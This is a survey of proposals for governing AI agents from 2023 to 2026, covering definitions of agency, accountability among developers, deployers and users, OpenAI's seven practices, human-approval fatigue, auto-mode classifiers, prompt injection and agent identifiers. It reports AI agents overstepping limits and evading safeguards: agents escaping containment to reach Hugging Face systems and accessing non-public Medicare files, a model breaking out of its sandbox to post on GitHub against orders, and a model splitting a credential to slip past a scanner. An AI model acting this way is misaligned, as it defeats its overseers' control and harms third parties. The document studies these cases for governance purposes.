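# Proposals for Governing AI Agents, 2023 to 2026

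## What AI agents are and why they prompted separate proposals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues complex goals by taking actions, with limited direct supervision. A person might ask one to book a holiday, answer routine email or fix a fault in a program, and leave it to work out the steps. Since 2023 AI companies, academics and think tanks have proposed ways to govern agents, and governments later joined them. Some proposals set working practices for the companies that build and run agents. Others would mark agents so that outsiders can recognise them, keep records of their actions, or set up shared technical systems for their dealings with shops, banks and each other.

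Most of these agents are built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. Additional software turns the model into an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this software scaffolding. It provides extra prompts, a memory, a planning routine and access to outside tools. AutoGPT, an early example from 2023, takes a high-level goal from the user and repeatedly has a language model write out some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. The action is typically a command to another program, such as a web browser or a weather service. Each running copy of an agent, with its own user, history, memory and tools, is called an instance, and two instances of the same agent can behave quite differently.

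A chatbot interacts only with its user, while an agent also interacts directly with the world, for example with a flight-booking site. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to distinguish the two. It distinguishes agents from ordinary software, such as a sorting routine, by their ability to adapt to a vague request instead of needing exact instructions. The contrast with chatbots matters more for harm. If a chatbot writes malicious code, somebody usually has to run it before it does damage. An agent can hack a website without a person running the code, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent products by Casper and colleagues, gives this as one reason to expect new risks.

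### Agency as a matter of degree

Two definitions from 2023 recur in the later proposals, and both treat agency as something a system can have more or less of.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the word "agenticness". In its white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, break the idea into four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can manage. A system that answers analytical questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts texts into "law" and "programming".
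- Environmental complexity concerns the settings in which the system can succeed: how many fields, parties and tools they involve, and over how long a time. Expert play at any board game takes more than expert play at chess alone.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff can handle a request nobody has made before, and a rule-based phone menu cannot.
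- Independent execution is how reliably the system reaches its goals with little human help. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than a car that needs a driver throughout.

Ten months earlier, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) had proposed four axes of their own in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if built to achieve a quantifiable objective. Long-term planning covers decisions that depend on one another over time and predictions that reach far ahead. In their example of a literature review, a researcher using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes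 the notes, while a more agentic system would need only the topic. Chan and colleagues do not consider autonomy alone enough for agency. They exclude many factory robots that run for long periods without an operator, because these robots work within strict confines and affect only the product in front of them.

The two lists overlap a good deal, and the OpenAI paper cites the earlier one for its usage. They differ on competence. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from performance on a given task, but their wording (how *reliably* can the system achieve its goals?) makes performance part of the measure. Directness of impact, from the earlier list, doesn't depend on performance. A clumsy agent with access to a bank account would score low on independent execution but high on directness of impact, and it is the kind of agent a regulator might worry about.

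Neither list contains a threshold. Shavit and colleagues say that no clear line separates agents from a system like GPT-4, the model OpenAI was then selling. Anyone who wants to count agents or write a rule for them therefore has to pick a cut-off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the first catalogue, required among other things that a system reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and do most of a task independently while leaving critical decisions to the user. These criteria, along with tests for impact and practicality, reduced 95 candidates to 30. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by the AI company Anthropic, uses a much looser definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A chatbot that can send a single email meets this definition but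 not the Index's. Critics dispute whether "agent" can serve as a legal category at all.

### The parties, and a plane ticket to Japan

Shavit and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how many parties can contribute to one bad purchase. A user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

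The developer, which built the underlying model, could have made it more reliable and better at following users' goals. The deployer, which runs the agent as a service and connects the model to tools, could have blocked any action the user had not approved. The user, who gives the agent its goal, could have refused to let a system with a known record of mistakes make purchases. The airline, which is a tool provider because it runs an outside service the agent uses, could have required a person's consent before selling the ticket.

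All four also have a defence. The developer can say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour in a product that someone else builds, as the white paper acknowledges. The deployer can say that the model picked the ticket, and that customers would have little use for an agent that asks permission at every step. The user asked only for cake ingredients. The airline received what looked like an ordinary order and could not have known about the cheesecake, because a tool provider sees only what reaches its own service, whereas deployers can generally see everything an agent puts out, as the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues notes.

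Shavit and colleagues worry that when an agent causes harm, each party will blame another, and that in the worst case the blame will fall on one that could not reasonably have prevented the harm. They want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. They propose that society agree on baseline practices, so that after an accident people can identify who is responsible by checking who failed to follow them. They suggest seven candidate practices, including testing an agent before use and making sure someone can switch it off.

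A fifth party, the compute provider, operates the hardware on which the agent runs. It has no role in the cheesecake story and could hardly have caught one foolish purchase. It becomes important when an agent keeps causing harm and the user cannot or will not stop it, because the provider can shut the agent down.

In real products, these roles can overlap. If an outside company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's systems, OpenAI is the developer, but the two companies share the role of deployer. Shavit and colleagues suggest that responsibility might also depend on context, with more falling on the user of a diagnostic agent when that user is a hospital doctor, and more on the deployer when the same kind of agent is a consumer app. Companies can settle part of this by contract, and *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a guide from the law firm Mayer Brown, advises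 them to allocate liability for an agent's actions in advance. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the airline may have no agreement with either the developer or the deployer.

Some scholars object that calling AI systems "agents" distracts from the people responsible. Chan and colleagues (2023) respond with principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose information and incentives differ. Delegating work does not free the principal from responsibility. For example, courts can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. On this view, calling software an agent does not shift moral responsibility onto the software.

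### Risks specific to agents

The 2024 paper on visibility gives the fullest early list of risks specific to agents. It starts from the premise that agents can carry out tasks without human involvement. An agent may then take several consequential actions in a row before anyone notices, and the user's own expertise no longer limits what it can do.

Losing that limit makes malicious use easier. If agents became as capable as human scientists, someone who could not plan and carry out a chemistry experiment might have an agent do it. The paper also mentions influence campaigns run by very persuasive agents.

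People can rely too much on agents without anyone intending harm. They already trust some automated systems more than they should, and they may turn to agents for legal or financial matters because a lawyer costs more and takes longer. A user without legal training may not notice when the agent makes a mistake. Stopping the agent can also disrupt other systems that depend on it, or put its user at a disadvantage if competitors keep theirs running.

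Some effects are delayed and diffuse. The paper's hypothetical example is an agent that continually finds, interviews and hires the candidates who will contribute most to a company over the long term, then analyses how they perform. A bias in its choices could take years to show, and might be visible only to someone who compared many companies using such agents.

Multi-agent effects arise from interactions between systems, each of which may look sound on its own. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to each other's trades as US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Agents built on the same model may also share its weaknesses. This concern has grown since 2024, because Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on just three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

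An agent may also create sub-agents, for instance by calling copies of itself to handle parts of a task. Each sub-agent can malfunction or be compromised by an attacker, and stopping an agent may also require finding and stopping its sub-agents. The paper identified no method for telling when an agent had created them.

In January 2024 most of this was still a forecast, and the paper acknowledged that agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks. Real incidents have followed. In July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. Both incidents happened in testing, before the systems reached customers, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent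 identity and accountability?* Neither fits the five headings well, because the agents went past limits that people had set for them. The 2024 paper treats this as a malfunction and doesn't give it its own heading, though it did not claim to be exhaustive.

Everyday use appears much less risky. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures call for caution because they cover only Anthropic's customers and rely on classifications by its own model, Claude. Human involvement fell as tasks grew harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

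The visibility paper argues that the existing rules and tests for AI models are not enough for agents. Pre-release tests miss what happens later, when deployers and users retrain a model, connect it to tools or wrap it in scaffolding. Watermarks in text and images do not help much either, because they do not mark an agent's purchases or bookings.

### How the proposals appeared

The February 2023 paper was mainly a warning. It argued that profit, military rivalry and scientific prestige would push developers towards more agentic systems, while the EU's AI Act, then in draft, sorted systems by how people used them and did not cover the development of agentic ones. In December 2023, OpenAI proposed remedies in its white paper and announced research grants of $10,000 to $100,000 each (OpenAI, *Research into Agentic AI Systems*, 2023). The visibility paper, published the next month, assessed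 identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, from January 2025, focused on the systems around agents. Alan Chan and colleagues compared training models to driving lessons, and argued that agents also need external infrastructure, just as roads need traffic lights and speed cameras. The first AI Agent Index followed in February. Legal scholars were also publishing by then. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a 2026 literature review, lists Noam Kolt's "Governing AI Agents" and "Law-Following AI" by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues among the law-review articles of 2025. The group of people writing about the subject was fairly small. Chan led three of the papers described here, Kolt had worked on the visibility paper, and O'Keefe on OpenAI's.

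In 2026 public bodies took up the subject. Singapore's media and technology regulator launched a framework for agentic AI in January, researchers at Berkeley published a risk-management profile in February, and the World Economic Forum proposed in May that every agent carry a record of what it may do (Glassman, *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated*, 2026). In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described governance mechanisms for agents as "only just beginning to emerge". The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December.

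### Capability and use in late 2026

Agents have become much more capable since the first proposals, though by how much depends on the kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to press coverage relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models are weaker at judgment, and when they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam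 argues that benchmarks overstate what the models can do, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that show agents managing far shorter tasks in real work. Adoption is uneven. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from large organisations reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. A Deloitte survey of 501 US business leaders used a stricter measure and found that only 15% had scaled, coordinated deployments of several agents. In that survey, 70% said an inability to trust and govern agents held them back, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

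## Practices that developers proposed for building and running agents

In OpenAI's white paper of December 2023, Shavit and colleagues proposed baseline practices that could be used to judge fault. They distinguished this baseline from the legal "standard of care", a court's test of whether someone acted as a reasonable person in that position would have. A baseline could inform that test and shape legislation, insurance policies and terms of use. The paper made no firm recommendation on how to divide accountability among the parties.

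The white paper lists seven practices:

1. Test whether the agent suits the task.
2. Limit what the agent can do, and require a person's approval for the weightiest actions.
3. Give the agent cautious default behaviour.
4. Make its actions and reasoning legible to the user.
5. Have a second AI system monitor it automatically.
6. Make its actions attributable to a person or company, for instance through an identifier.
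7. Make sure that people can interrupt it and shut it down.

Shavit and colleagues wanted the practices to work in layers, so that one would catch failures that another missed. They called the full set insufficient for the systems of 2023, let alone for catastrophic risks from more advanced ones. They acknowledged a gap in security, since none of the seven practices stops an attacker from hijacking an agent. They also left out advice on training because methods were changing too quickly for best practices to settle. They listed more than 30 open questions about the practices and wanted them answered before anyone turned the practices into fixed rules.

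### Testing an agent, and how small errors add up

Either the deployer or the user should test whether the agent can reliably do the intended job in the conditions where it will be used, unless the stakes are low and the product makes clear that the agent is unreliable.

An agent may have to take dozens of correct actions in a row to finish a long task, and Shavit and colleagues point out that rare errors compound. They give no figures, but if each step succeeds with probability p, failures are independent, and one failed step ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. To complete 99% of such tasks, an agent can fail at only about one step in 10,000.

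A tester has to watch about 30,000 steps without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 10,000.

Real agents depart from these assumptions. Many notice when a command has failed and try again, which the formula doesn't account for. Errors also cluster, because an agent that misreads the request gets a series of steps wrong. For the same average error rate, more runs therefore finish without errors than the formula predicts. But p may fall as a task goes on, and a test of short tasks would not show that. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs until OpenAI trained them to do it.

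A deployer can make an agent easier to evaluate by testing each subtask separately. An early OpenAI customer building an agent to troubleshoot problems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, split the work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and wrote separate tests for each. If there are too many subtasks to test, Shavit and colleagues suggest starting with the risky ones, such as payments. An agent that does well on each subtask may still fail to chain them together reliably. It may also meet rare situations that no tester anticipated, a problem that has delayed self-driving cars. Shavit and colleagues see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

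The developers who proposed these practices left open how much testing is "sufficient" and when a user who takes an agent outside its intended conditions becomes responsible for the harm it causes. They also did not settle which dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, a developer or deployer must test for before release.

### Limits on what an agent may do

When tests cannot show whether an agent is safe, people can restrict what it does. The deployer can block some actions outright (the white paper's example is controlling weapons) and can make the agent stop at intervals until a person has reviewed its work and reauthorised it. Developers can build limits into the model, and users can add their own. For decisions where even a small chance of error is unacceptable, such as a large irreversible payment, the user approves the action each time.

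A capable agent may get around a ban on some action by, for example, emailing a person and persuading them to take it. Shavit and colleagues therefore proposed routing the agent's contacts with the outside world through monitored channels and running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. They doubted that existing sandboxes would hold highly capable agents, and asked how anyone could test a sandbox without risking the escape it is meant to prevent.

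According to OpenAI, one of its models worked on a public benchmark in 2026 with orders to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. But the benchmark's instructions told entrants to submit to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the environment meant to contain it, then submitted its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up in the same situation.

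The white paper does not settle which actions should require approval, or whether some, such as signing a contract, always should. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes one way to decide. A policy engine, conventional software outside the model, intercepts each request to use a tool and then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. In one example, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Another rule requires the user's agreement before an agent that has just read data from a suspicious source can send email to outsiders.

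This would have stopped the agent from buying an expensive ticket to Japan, however confident the model was that it needed the ticket to get the cheesecake. The engine is predictable, and people can test and audit it, but a simple rule cannot account for context. For example, it cannot distinguish an agent that reads a document and emails the summary its user wanted from one that reads a document and leaks it to a thief by email. Díaz and colleagues also acknowledge that writing rules for a very large number of possible actions is difficult.

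### Whether people read what they approve

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions offers no protection if the person approves them without reading. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that users who must approve many actions have to decide quickly, often without enough context to understand them. They asked whether measures such as a minimum review time could keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", and how to measure whether oversight was meaningful.

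Much of the evidence since then comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, described an agent that could freely read files in its working directory but by default had to ask before changing code or systems. Users could grant standing permission for routine tasks.

In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic compared Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.

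Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures do not establish it, because experienced users may take on harder work that needs more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), and neither reason is obviously about safety.

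Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has more direct evidence. It compares human approval with "auto mode", in which a classifier (an AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each tool call instead of the user. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but this alone is weak evidence because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Users' settings are stronger evidence. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

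Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked it in 937 of the same cases, or 89%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with fatigue. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

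Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a change that also makes the product more convenient. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. The published account does not give the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocked in the same experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. These weaknesses could change the figures but are unlikely to eliminate such a wide gap. People appear to miss most dangerous commands that are mixed in with dozens of routine ones.

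The comparison from real use is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may also have differed in the work they were doing.

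The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He also points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

The evidence that auto mode stops attacks is mixed. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran with no permission checks, so most of the protection in this test came from the models rather than auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these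 attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

People may oversee agents better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes Plan Mode, in which Claude Code presents its whole plan and the user can edit it before any work begins. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must reflect taste, since a programmer can dislike a safe plan, but it suggests that people read the plans. A plan cannot cover everything the agent will encounter, so the user still needs a way to step in later.

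Anthropic concluded from its February study that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells autonomous agents and so benefits from this position, but its later experiment supports the part about routine approvals. The experiment gives no reason to drop approval for rare, serious actions, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The result also complicates the white paper's plan for judging fault, because if the baseline treats a click as informed consent, users will be blamed for problems they were very unlikely to notice.

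### Default behaviour

Because users can't specify everything in advance, Shavit and colleagues proposed that developers give models common-sense defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money and reaching the goal in the least disruptive way. Users could override these defaults, although an agent might still refuse to carry out deliberate harm. Either default would have weighed against buying the plane ticket without anyone having to read a prompt.

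The developer or deployer can also have the agent ask when it is unsure what the user wants. Too many questions make the agent tiresome to use, and the answers may reveal private information. Asking does not guarantee a good result, because some models tell users what they seem to want to hear. In an example from Anthropic's framework, an agent told to "organize my files" should ask before it deletes what it takes to be duplicates and moves the rest into new folders.

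According to Anthropic's account from April 2026, the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over making assumptions. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it does so more often than people interrupt it. When it stops, the most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops are to get approval or confirmation. These figures do not measure whether the model asks at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not.

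In their white paper, Shavit and colleagues did not settle how to balance conflicting defaults. The model that submitted its work to GitHub had conflicting instructions from the people running it and from the benchmark, and it followed the wrong ones. They also asked who is responsible for a missing default when a deployer uses a model for a purpose its developer did not anticipate.

### Shutting an agent down

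Someone has to be able to stop the agent if the other practices fail. Shavit and colleagues suggest requiring deployers to always let the user withdraw a particular power, such as access to bank credentials, or end the run.

Switching off an agent partway through a task can cause problems. In the white paper's example, a user switches off an agent that has sent only two of the invitations for a five-person meeting. The paper proposes that the agent prepare a fallback procedure before it starts. In this case, a script would tell the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. Longer and more complicated tasks need more complicated fallbacks, and some of these fallbacks might need a second agent to carry them out.

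People can also serve as the fallback, but only if there are enough of them. Suppose a company's loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time and a few employees handle those cases. If a shared fault stops every copy at once, those employees face the whole workload and loan approvals stop. Such a failure is rare, so a manager would find it hard to justify paying for spare staff.

Shavit and colleagues suggest that developers or deployers keep an agent from obstructing its own shutdown by making "shut down gracefully when requested by the user" its highest-priority goal. They allow a possible exception for an agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency. The shutdown command also has to reach every sub-agent the agent has started, and every sub-agent those have started. This remains difficult, and in April 2026 Anthropic was still exploring how users could follow and steer work that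 several sub-agents do in parallel.

If the user does not stop a harmful agent, the deployer or the compute provider can. Either might share responsibility for serious ongoing harm that it could have stopped but did not. To act in time, they would need to know roughly what agents they are running, which puts users' privacy at risk. Shavit and colleagues also suggest automatic triggers, like the circuit breakers that suspend trading when share prices fall too far. A sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts might set one off.

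The developers left several questions open, mostly about power over agents: what records a compute provider should keep, when an outsider may stop someone else's agent, and what would prevent a provider from using this power to police harmless activity. They also considered agents that nobody can stop, either because the agent has copied itself elsewhere or because too much depends on it. They suggested establishing in advance that an agent's developers, deployers and users remain accountable for harm after they lose control of it, which would give them a reason to maintain control.

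In 2026, OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after the model misbehaved during limited internal use. This was an easy case because OpenAI had developed the model, ran it and employed the people using it. It provides little evidence about how stopping a model would work when the user, the deployer and the data centre belong to three different organisations.

### What later developer documents added and left out

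The later documents fill some of the gaps in the white paper and drop other parts of it. The broadest is *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and its co-authors, which examines agents that users address in everyday language. The white paper deals mainly with agents that do the wrong thing, but Gabriel and colleagues also worry about users becoming emotionally or materially dependent on an agent that does what they want. They argue that tests of the model alone miss such effects, and call for tests of people and agents together, of several agents at once, and of effects on society.

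| Source | Date | What it adds to the seven practices | What it drops or treats lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues | April 2024 | Manipulation, dependence on the agent, privacy, fair access; tests that include users and society | Follows ethical themes, so it is harder to use as a checklist after an accident |
| Díaz and colleagues | May 2025 | Defences against hijacking; a policy engine outside the model; permissions that change with the task | Shutdown and fallback procedures; the division of fault between companies |
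| Anthropic | August 2025 | Privacy between tasks; defences against hijacking; read-only access by default | Fallback procedures; shutdown by outside parties; identifiers |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Tests built from observed failures; checks on whole sequences of actions; release in stages, with power to pause or roll back | Duties of tool providers and compute providers; identifiers |

Security is the largest addition. Díaz and colleagues say prompt injection is possible because language models do not rigorously separate the user's instructions from the other text they read. An agent with a memory can also store a malicious instruction and act on it in a later, unrelated task. Google's response combines the policy engine, which sets hard limits, with AI-based defences that look for suspicious content fixed rules would miss. These defences can fail against a new kind of attack, so Díaz and colleagues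 do not consider them enough on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

They would also narrow an agent's permissions to fit its current task. An agent helping with creative writing, for instance, would be unable to delete files until the user asked for something that required it. This approach adapts better to an agent that does many kinds of work than the white paper's limits, which are mostly fixed in advance. However, it depends on some part of the system correctly working out what the user currently wants.

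Privacy also gets more attention. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that learns of a confidential decision while helping one department and then mentions it to another. Each action may look harmless on its own, so asking the user to approve each one might not prevent the leak.

The white paper's central concern is how to divide responsibility among the parties. Google's and Anthropic's documents contain much less about who should answer for harm when several companies contributed to it. They give advice to customers and other developers, but they are mainly about what a company can do in its own products.

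### What developers adopted, and what they changed in 2026

Anthropic put several of the practices into its products. Users can stop Claude at any time, choose which tools it may use, and set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". It is less clear how far Google has gone. Its 2025 paper presents the two layers as the company's own approach, but *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025), a summary of the work on Google's research site, calls the framework "aspirational". Google has since released a sample customer-service agent with safeguards outside the model that verify its actions and block dangerous requests (Help Net Security, *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*). The sample shows other developers how to build such controls, but it is not evidence that all of Google's own products have them.

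Companies have made less visible progress on the parts of the white paper that require them to cooperate. Neither Google's paper nor the Anthropic and OpenAI documents of 2025 and 2026 describe a prepared fallback like the one in the meeting example, or an arrangement for a data centre to stop a customer's agent.

OpenAI's main revision in 2026 changed how much of an agent's behavior its safeguards judged at once. The older safeguards judged one action at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence whose individual steps looked acceptable. OpenAI's long-running model learned to get around them. In one case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner did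 not detect it.

After pausing access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to follow its instructions for longer, and let users see more clearly what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to examine. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out before running.

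OpenAI restored limited access to the model and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of internal use. But the agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July were under evaluation, so safeguards on internal use by staff cover only part of the problem.

Anthropic's main revision was to make auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. It cited the evidence on approval fatigue and users' wish for fewer interruptions. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode still judges each tool call separately, although it considers some context, such as whether a code repository is public. OpenAI's experience with the split credential suggests that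 judging calls separately could be a weakness.

Both companies made these changes on their own authority. Anthropic replaced the approval rule in its 2025 framework about a year after publishing it, and gave users a week's notice. The framework allowed for revision, and the evidence supported this change. A regulator might have taken years to drop a rule that protected few people. But a company's freedom to change its rules quickly also lets it abandon a practice that works, without anyone outside the company having to agree.

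Competition makes companies more likely to drop their checks on agents. Shavit and colleagues imagine a software company whose rival appears to be using coding agents without supervision. The agents work fast but occasionally introduce serious security flaws. The company fears losing customers, so it drops its own checks, and soon every firm has vulnerable software, although each would have preferred to go more slowly. A voluntary practice offers little protection here because it puts only the firms that follow it at a disadvantage.

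Customers also struggle to tell which firms are careful. Anthropic pointed out in April 2026 that there is no rigorous standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they signal uncertainty. Each company tests its own systems by its own methods, without independent verification. Anthropic proposed that standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintain shared benchmarks with industry groups and encourage more third-party testing.

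## Identifying an agent and the person behind it

The plan in OpenAI's white paper for judging fault depends on attributing an agent's actions to a person or company, because nobody can check whether an unidentified user or deployer followed the baseline practices.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to identify who is behind an agent. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in its own evaluation. But according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to tell that the agents were OpenAI's. That became clear only when the two investigations connected.

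Most proposals would have agents carry identification from the start. Chocron and colleagues instead propose a way to trace an agent to its owner after the agent causes harm.

### What an identifier shows, and to whom

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs or requests that shows either that an agent is involved or which agent it is. Chan and colleagues set out three design choices for identifiers in their visibility paper.

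The designer has to decide which outputs carry the identifier. An image can carry a watermark, while a request to a website can carry an extra line of text in its header. Because some outputs matter more than others, a deployer might mark every purchase but mark requests for computing power only above a certain size.

Another choice is who can see an agent's identifier. When an agent makes a payment, the identifier could be visible to the bank, the person receiving the money, or both. Other agents may also need to see it so that people can investigate problems between agents.

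The designer also chooses how specific the identifier is. It might show only that an agent was involved, which is enough to tell people they are not dealing with a human or to count how often agents act in risky settings. A unique identifier lets an investigator link an action to one agent and to its user, deployer and developer, but it also exposes more about the user.

Chan and colleagues would attach an "agent card" with further information. The card could describe the underlying model, including its test results and past incidents. It could list the agent's tools, permissions and expected lifetime, and show whether a person or another agent started it. It could also name the user, the developers and the compute provider. One suggested entry records both the goal the user gave the agent and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing. Knowing about a mismatch would be very useful, but somebody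 would have to infer the second goal from the agent's behaviour and could get it wrong.

If several people report an agent for running financial scams, a regulator could use the identifier from the transactions to look up the agent's card, then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. Detailed cards cost more to compile and intrude more on the user's privacy, so Chan and colleagues would ask for more detail only where the activity is riskier.

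### Why each running copy needs its own ID

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system its own ID, much as a tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history. The ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as past incidents.

A model's name isn't enough to identify an agent, because an attacker may have hijacked one instance of the model and left thousands of others alone. Existing identifiers don't solve this problem. A service can cancel a misbehaving agent's access token, but the token applies only to that service, so the agent can continue elsewhere. A user account separates one user's activity from another's, but it doesn't distinguish between agents run by the same user. A request can include the system's name as plain text, but anyone can enter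 a false name.

Instance IDs could also link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. In one hypothetical case, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and it creates sub-agents through several deployers to make the calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. After victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably identify the user through internet providers' records as well, so the IDs would mainly save time. The scammer could also choose deployers that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone company refuses calls without them.

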